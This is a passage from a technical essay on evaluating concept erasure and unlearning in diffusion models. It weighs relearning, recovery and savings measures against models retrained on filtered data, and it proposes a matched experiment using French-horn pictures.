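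| Edit | $(s,v,n)$ after the edit | $(s,v,n)$ after training on trout | Does "church" work again? | Were the details kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the shared weight | (0.7, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Deletes the details | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | no | no |
| Cuts the link to the word | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | no | yes |

ESD behaves like the edit to the shared weight and UCE like the cut link. So if a concept returns after unrelated training, that is good evidence that the model kept it. If it doesn't return, that is hardly evidence either way, because the edit may have given the word a stable new meaning that training on trout wouldn't be expected to change.

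Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give much the same explanation for the fragile methods in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They brought Van Gogh's style back in a SalUn model by training it on pictures without that style. In their account, training with methods like ESD, SalUn and gradient ascent never converges on the erasure objective, while a second loss term, which protects other concepts, keeps the weights close to the original ones. Because the edited model has not settled at a stable point, ordinary training can move it back towards the original.

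DiMUM trains the model to memorize other pictures under the target's name, so that it converges to a new solution. This should make the edit harder to undo by accident. The old pictures may still be in the model, though, because it could learn the new ones just as firmly if training only cut the link between the target's name and the old pictures.

Suriyakumar and colleagues study a model that predicts noise just by multiplying the noisy picture by a matrix. They assume that erasure has set the matrix to zero along the concept's directions, and prove that fine-tuning on data that overlaps with those directions makes it nonzero there again. Taken at face value, this would weaken the case for retained knowledge, because the concept would return even if the edit had removed it completely.

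But I don't think the theorem is about concepts returning. Along a single direction, the model predicts the noise as $w\,x_t$, and the best value of $w$ is

$$w=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\sigma^2+1-\alpha_t}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the training pictures vary along that direction. At $\alpha_t=0.5$, a model trained on pictures that do vary, with $\sigma^2=1$, has $w=0.71$. If the fine-tuning pictures have nothing of the concept, $\sigma^2=0$ and training moves $w$ from zero to 1.41. With that value the model treats everything along the direction as noise and removes it. The weight has come back, but the concept hasn't. Setting $w=0$ is also an odd way to define erasure, because a model that predicts no noise along a direction leaves all the noise in the picture.

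### Savings

A return in 200 steps sounds fast, but fast compared with what? Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who memorized lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, answered the question by comparing the time he needed to relearn a list with the time it had taken him to learn it, and called the difference savings. The same measure works here, except that the comparison should be with a model that never had the concept. With $N_\theta(q)$ and $N_{\text{filtered}}(q)$ for the training steps that the two models need, as in the definition of removal by relearning cost,

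$$\text{savings}(q)=1-\frac{N_\theta(q)}{N_{\text{filtered}}(q)}$$

Savings of 1 mean that the edited model needed no training, and savings of 0 mean that it needed as much as a model that had never learned the concept. The same formula works with the number of training pictures in place of steps, which may be more revealing, since three pictures of churches show only a small part of what churches can look like.

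None of the image studies above reports this comparison, so the numbers in the next table are invented. They give the training steps each model needs to draw a church half the time, and the training steps it needs to learn a toy that none of the models has seen.

| Model (invented numbers) | Steps for churches | Savings | Steps for the new toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without churches | 400 | 0 | 300 |
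| ESD | 60 | 85% | 300 |
| UCE | 20 | 95% | 300 |
| Gradient ascent | 500 | −25% | 600 |

The conclusion for ESD and UCE would be clear, but only because of the top row. Relearning in 60 steps would mean little if the model trained without churches needed 70. That is plausible, because models trained on almost no art can pick up a painter's style from a few examples, as the next section describes, so learning a style quickly may be normal.

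The gradient ascent row shows why the toy matters. The edited model retains some knowledge of churches, but the edit also damaged it, so it learns everything at half speed. Its 500 steps are equivalent to about 250 steps of a healthy model, and correcting for this raises its savings from a negative value to 37.5%. Without the correction, the edit would seem to have removed churches completely. A developer could also make an edited model slow to fine-tune on purpose, so low savings wouldn't prove removal either.

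The test images should also differ from the images used to retrain the model. Otherwise, a model that has only memorized five photographs will appear to have recovered its earlier knowledge of churches.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the need for the missing baseline. They object to relearning time because nobody can say how many steps would mean that knowledge was hidden and how many that it was removed. Their alternative uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events.

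The experiment makes a language model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on four fifths of them, and tests it on the remaining fifth. Retraining on the dates of other events can't teach the model when the World Health Organization was founded. If the retrained model gets that date right, the date was still in the weights after unlearning, and retraining only undid a general suppression of answers.

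Retraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after each of three unlearning methods restored its accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The model had learned these facts in its main training. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing gives 25% on four-option questions. If the original scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still show a recovery of 31%, but 88% is far above that.

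Deeb and Roger also checked the design on a model they had built to hide facts. They trained half of its layers on invented birthdays, then trained the other half to unlearn some of them, so the dates still had to be in the model. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and went back up to 83% after retraining. The test can still miss knowledge if an edit hides each fact in a different part of the network, because undoing some of the hiding wouldn't undo the rest.

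They also found that when the model had learned the facts by extra fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, for two of the three methods. So a study that teaches an image model a new concept and then erases it may overstate how well the erasure method works.

The simplest image counterpart would be to erase ten unrelated objects in one edit, retrain the model on five of them and test it on the other five. Pictures of tench and parachutes don't show what a French horn looks like. Suriyakumar and colleagues came close, but they hadn't erased the trout and roses in their training set. Retraining on concepts that the same edit erased should better undo whatever the edit did to all of them.

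Objects are not quite like dates, because a model might piece together a church from castles. Single pictures are a better match, since nobody could guess from Van Gogh's other paintings that the cypress in *Starry Night* stands on the left. Kumari and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion so that eight captions no longer made it return near copies of training images. Someone could retrain the edited model on four of the eight images and check whether it produces near copies of the other four again. A model that had never seen those images would almost never do so, so the experiment wouldn't need a model trained on filtered data. If the near copies didn't return, we'd learn less, because Kumari and colleagues edited the response to each caption separately, and this test can miss knowledge hidden that way.

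## Models trained on filtered data as the reference

The recovery and relearning tests all lack the same control, a model that never learned the concept. If researchers trained one on filtered data, its score on each test would supply the missing end of a scale:

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{erased}-\text{filtered}}{\text{original}-\text{filtered}}$$

Each term is a model's result on the same test. A score of 1 means that the erased model does as well as the original, and a score of 0 means that it does as badly as a model that never learned the concept. Lu and colleagues used learned embeddings to recover erased objects from UCE models in 71.2% of pictures. If the original model would have scored 75%, a filtered-data baseline of 5% gives a retained share of 0.95, and a baseline of 65% gives 0.62. In the second case, a few points of sampling error could change the share a lot, because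 the original model and the baseline would be only ten points apart. A negative share would mean that the erased model did worse than the model trained on filtered data.

### Known pictures and scattered concepts

Retraining is already the accepted standard for data unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training pictures from a model. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, call retraining a "concrete gold standard" and say that concept unlearning has no equivalent. In data unlearning, the developer has a list of the pictures and so knows exactly what to delete before retraining.

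A concept doesn't come with a list of the training images behind it, because a model may have learned a style, for example, from a large and unknown part of its training data, as Gandikota and colleagues write. In other ways, concepts are easier to remove. Park and Park (2025), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, note that removing one individual while the model keeps producing similar pictures is harder than removing the whole group.

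Some researchers, including George and colleagues, still want to use the retrained model as the standard for concepts. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue for this standard because the original model is often wrong. Before any edit, Stable Diffusion drew the Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape, and its pictures of R2D2 didn't match the prompt. If the original's pictures are the ground truth, an edit is penalized for changing one bad Tokyo Tower into another.

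Fuchi and Takagi didn't have the resources to train the reference model. They also point out that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce it exactly, because CLIP's training data aren't public. Even if a U-Net were trained without pictures of churches, its prompts would still pass through CLIP's text encoder, which learned the word "church" partly from such pictures.

### A T-shirt among handwritten digits

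A small experiment by Alberti and colleagues comes closest to a full comparison. They trained a diffusion model that takes no prompts on handwritten digits, with one picture of a T-shirt making up 1% of the training data. The T-shirt appeared in 0.74% of the model's samples. They also trained another model without the T-shirt and tried several ways of making the first model forget it.

The simplest method was further training on digits alone. The paper's own method, SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores), adds gradient ascent on the T-shirt to this training, and a setting $\lambda$ determines which noisy pictures it trains on. The table adds the retained share to the paper's results. A higher negative log-likelihood means the model gives the T-shirt a lower probability.

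| Model | T-shirts in 30,720 samples | Negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt | Retained share, samples | Retained share, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on digits | 0.04% | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| SISS, $\lambda=0$ | 0.003% | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| SISS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0% | 8.09 | 0 | −0.37 |
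| Gradient ascent | not reported | 15.79 | – | −1.86 |

Measured by likelihood, further training on digits covered about 4% of the distance to the retrained model, although sample counts alone would suggest that it had nearly reproduced that model.

The two measures are consistent. Researchers usually report such likelihoods in bits per pixel. If Alberti and colleagues did too, the rise from 1.00 to 1.04 adds up to about 31 bits over the 784 pixels of an image. That makes the T-shirt a few billion times less probable, more than enough to keep it out of the samples. The retrained model differs from the original by about 4,000 bits.

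The loss for retraining explains how a model can stop drawing the T-shirt and still be so good at it. Let $\mathcal L_X$ be the average denoising loss on all $n$ training pictures and $\mathcal L_A$ the average on the $k$ pictures to forget. The loss on the remaining pictures is

$$\mathcal L_{X\setminus A}=\frac{n}{n-k}\,\mathcal L_X-\frac{k}{n-k}\,\mathcal L_A$$

If a T-shirt makes up 1% of the data, the two weights are 100/99 and 1/99. The T-shirt also contributes a hundredth of $\mathcal L_X$, so its net weight is $1/99-1/99=0$. At low noise levels, where a noisy T-shirt is easy to tell from a noisy digit, the loss therefore doesn't constrain what the model does with the T-shirt. The original model, which denoises the T-shirt well, and a model trained from scratch on digits, which denoises it badly, are both close to a minimum, and which one we get depends on the starting weights.

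At high noise levels, a noisy T-shirt and a noisy digit look alike, and a model trained on digits learns to treat both as digits. Sampling then rarely moves towards a T-shirt, although the model could still finish one. Park and Park's summary of earlier work supports this split between early and late steps. It says that sampling separates different kinds of pictures at roughly step 750 of 1,000 and settles on an individual training picture at around step 250. So a model can avoid producing a picture even without prompts or any training to avoid it.

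SISS with $\lambda=0.5$ errs in the other direction. Alberti and colleagues multiply the second term of the loss by $1+s$ to speed up forgetting, which gives the T-shirt a net weight of $-s/99$. The loss then keeps falling as the model gets worse at the T-shirt, so it has no minimum, and they have to limit that term's gradient to about 10% of the other's. *ReTrack* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that SISS depends on this biased gradient-ascent term and that the importance sampling in its name mainly saves computation.

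Alberti and colleagues count a higher negative log-likelihood for the T-shirt as better, and present SISS as an improvement even on the retrained model. But if the aim is to match a model that never saw the T-shirt, SISS raised the negative log-likelihood too far. A model still holds information about one particular T-shirt if it gives that T-shirt a lower probability than a digit model that never saw it would.

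This case is very clean because the forgotten item is a single picture that resembles none of the digits. The filter is therefore perfect, and there are no similar pictures for the edit to damage. In a larger experiment on 30,000 celebrity faces, Alberti and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. They added noise to a face up to step 250, had the model restore it, and measured how similar the result was to the original. SISS lowered the similarity from 0.87 to 0.36. On the usual noise schedule, the noisy picture still contains about 0.72 times the original, so a model that had never seen the face would probably restore a good part of it. Without a retrained model's score, nobody can tell whether 0.36 is too high or too low.

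### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known model trained on filtered data is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain without explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark for inappropriate content. A detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

The drop of about half is only a rough measure of how much of a concept retraining removes, so it shouldn't limit what we ask of an edit. The filter was imperfect, and some of the 417 images may come from training pictures that it missed. The detector presumably makes mistakes as well. Users also reported that version 2.0 produced worse pictures in general, which could have lowered the count regardless of the filter.

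The versions also differ in ways other than the filter. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) compared version 2.1, a close successor, with the first series. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder and trained on a larger dataset that includes captions in other languages. To imitate an artist, it needed more pictures of their work than the first series did, and Verma and colleagues suspect the text encoder is the cause. A filter for explicit images probably wouldn't make painters harder to imitate.

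The developers would have had to train version 2.0 again without the filter to isolate its effect. Gandikota and colleagues note that the expense of retraining makes it hard to connect particular changes in the data to what a model can do.

### A model that had seen almost no art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, built a much better filtered-data model. They started with a collection of photographs, dropped every picture whose caption contained an art-related keyword, and then dropped pictures that CLIP scored as similar to art terms. About 9.1 million photographs remained. They trained the U-Net and the image encoder from scratch on these, and replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder that has never processed an image. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours. (They give 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same number that Gandikota and colleagues give for version 2.0.)

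They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, each from 9 to 50 paintings, with a small set of added weights called an adapter. One loss term trained the model to reproduce the paintings when the prompt contained a new style word, and another kept its predictions unchanged when the word was absent.

The art-free model learned the styles well. It scored 0.34 for similarity to the artist's real work, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, and 76.2% of participants in a user study preferred its version. When Ren and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data included millions of artworks, the two models did about equally well at restyling existing pictures.

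Even a model never trained on an art style, then, can normally learn it from a couple of dozen examples. If a model with Van Gogh's style erased can reproduce it after training on twenty of his paintings, we can't infer that it had kept any knowledge of the style. It might have needed almost as many paintings as a model never trained on his work. The result also helps explain the DreamBooth experiments in which an erased style came back stronger than it had been before erasure, since a few concentrated examples can teach a style better than the original training did.

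Ren and colleagues didn't report how many training steps each model needed to reach a given quality, so Stable Diffusion may still have learned faster. They also tested only styles. When they analyzed which training images influenced the pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they found mainly photographs, which suggests that ordinary photographs teach a model much of what it needs to imitate a style. Photographs without French horns may teach it much less about the shape of a French horn.

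A test that left the weights frozen did separate the two models. StyleAligned copies the style of a reference picture, without training, by letting pictures share self-attention while the model generates them. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 on the art-free model. The gap is consistent with frozen-weight tests detecting knowledge of art that relearning tests miss. But Stable Diffusion was trained on about 600 million pictures, and a stronger model might do better at StyleAligned for reasons unrelated to art.

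### How many pictures a model needs

Verma and colleagues looked for the imitation threshold, the number of training pictures at which a model begins to imitate a concept. The ideal experiment would start with a dataset that had no pictures by an artist, add them one at a time, and train a new model after each addition. Even a search that halves the range at each step would need about 17 models to cover 100,000 pictures. Verma and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million for a single artist.

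Instead they compared artists who already differed in how many of their works were in the training data. They estimated this number for two sets of 400 artists, one classical and one modern, then generated 1,000 pictures per artist and measured how closely these resembled the real works. They sorted the artists by number of training pictures and used a standard algorithm to find the point where the resemblance jumped.

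| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 |

The estimate assumes that artists with the same number of pictures are interchangeable and that the model learns equally much from every picture of a style. In a small but encouraging check, an art expert rated pictures in 20 styles, and the ratings agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases.

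These thresholds are far higher than the 9 to 50 paintings in the *Opt-In Art* experiment because an adapter trains only on the chosen paintings, while in ordinary training a hundred Van Goghs are mixed with two billion other pictures.

This result partly supports using models trained on filtered data as the reference. A filter can miss a few dozen of an artist's pictures and still leave a model that doesn't respond to the artist's name. But Verma and colleagues prompted with names, so a model below the threshold may still have learned something about the artist. A model that had seen eighty paintings by an artist might have learned the brushwork without connecting it to the name. It could then do better than a model that had seen none when tested with a learned embedding or by relearning.

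### What filters miss

A filter has to be very thorough to get a famous artist below the threshold. Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 Van Gogh images in the training data, so a filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of them to get below the threshold of 112.

Captions alone can't reliably identify which pictures show a concept. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa appears in 19 pictures under his full name and in 15,850 under "Mossa", so searching captions for the full name would remove almost none of his work. The concept was also absent from about 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned it. Filtering by name would therefore delete many pictures that don't show the concept, and the new model might differ from the original for that reason.

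Ren and colleagues filtered carefully, but some art remained. When they checked 10,000 pictures by hand, they found art in 315 before filtering and in about 71 afterwards, mainly in photographs of things like sculptures and logos. At that rate, roughly 65,000 of the 9.1 million training pictures still contain art. They found no paintings in the sample, but with a sample that size, the whole set could still include as many as about 2,700. That is many times the threshold for a single artist, though the paintings would presumably be by many different artists.

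*Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) points out that pictures generated by other AI models can also leak human art styles from those models' training data into a filtered dataset.

### What models can draw without having seen it

That paper also describes two ways for a model to develop painting styles without training on human art, one of which draws on photographs of nature. So the reference model may score well above zero on a concept absent from its training data. Alberti and colleagues allow for this by defining the goal as an unlearned model that doesn't generate the deleted pictures unless it could arrive at them from the remaining data.

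A model trained on filtered data can still assemble a church from other buildings. This makes it a useful reference for judging what an edited model knows, because its score shows how much of the recovery comes from general ability. Some people will see it as a flaw, since a company that wants no churches at all won't be satisfied with an edited model that matches the reference.

### One retrained model is a single draw

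Training twice on the same data can produce different models, and Wang and colleagues list this randomness among the main difficulties of unlearning. If a single model trained on filtered data scores 4% on a recovery test and the erased model scores 9%, we can't tell whether the gap comes from retained knowledge or from this randomness.

Wang and colleagues describe studies that compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by measuring the Euclidean distance between their weights. This measure is useless for large networks because two networks trained from different random starts can behave alike with very different weights, whereas an edited model stays close to the original it came from. An edit that had removed the concept completely could therefore look like a failure.

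Comparing outputs is better, but it still needs a second retrained model. For example, George and colleagues report a FADE score of 130 for TILDE on art styles, which is hard to judge without the score between two models retrained on the same filtered data.

### The matched experiment

The experiment that would answer these objections trains two models on data that differ in only one concept. French horns would be a good choice, because a model could hardly assemble one from other objects. Researchers would train the first model on a few thousand pictures of French horns and nine million other photographs. For the second, they would replace the horn pictures with other photographs, so that both training sets are the same size. Both models would start from the same weights and use the same text encoder, such as BERT.

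A filter might miss horns in the background of orchestra photographs. Researchers could avoid this problem by inserting an invented object, such as a computer-drawn toy, into photographs, because they would know every picture that contains it. The T-shirt experiment had the same advantage.

Both models should be trained from scratch. Training one on images without horns and then fine-tuning a copy on images with them would take less compute, but the results of Deeb and Roger suggest that this would make the erasure methods look more effective than they are.

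The researchers would then apply ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and gradient ascent to copies of both the model trained on horn pictures and its twin trained without them. If ESD-u makes both models equally bad at restoring a noisy picture of a horn, the damage is general. If the model trained on horn pictures still does better than its twin after the edit, the difference can only come from those pictures or from chance.

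Three pairs of twins with different random starts would give a rough idea of how much chance affects the results. If each model took as many GPU-hours as the art-free model, all six would take about 69,000, less than half as many as Stable Diffusion. The edits would add little to this.

Before testing any erased model, the researchers should compare the two unedited models, one trained with the horn pictures and one without, because a test on which both score the same can't measure what those pictures taught. Inversion may well fail this check, since it rebuilt recognisable photographs even from a network with random weights. For the tests that pass, the predictions are as follows.

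| Test | If erasure steers around the concept | If erasure destroys the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss on horn pictures, empty prompt | same as the original | at least as high as the filtered twin |
| Name as prompt, with extra noise | horns return more often than in the twin | horns are as rare as in the twin |
| Learned embedding, or a half-finished picture | close to the original | no better than the twin |
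| Further training on horn pictures | far fewer steps than the twin needs | about as many steps, after correcting for general damage |
| Further training on unrelated pictures | horns may return | horns stay away |

People who think it is enough to cut the link between word and image would make no prediction for most of these rows, because they don't mind what the model does with inputs that customers never use. The filtered twin would still give them a natural standard for the replacement picture, since it would show what a model trained without images of French horns draws for "French horn".

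The rows can give different results. Lu and colleagues define destruction by the unconditional likelihood, so their definition directly covers only the first row. An edit could raise the loss to the twin's level and still leave a model that relearns horns in a tenth of the steps the twin needs. Based on the measurements so far, UCE should match the original model on the first row, gradient ascent should overshoot the twin on several rows, and ESD-u is the hardest to predict.

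No published study seems to have run the whole design. Alberti and colleagues ran the sampling and likelihood parts on one T-shirt, and Ren and colleagues ran the relearning part on art styles, without erasing anything. Researchers could extend Ren and colleagues' study by training a second model on the art-free model's photographs plus a known set of paintings. The art-free model already picks up styles from a few examples, so styles would be a poor choice for the relearning test. The second model's training data should therefore also include a few objects unfamiliar to the art-free model.
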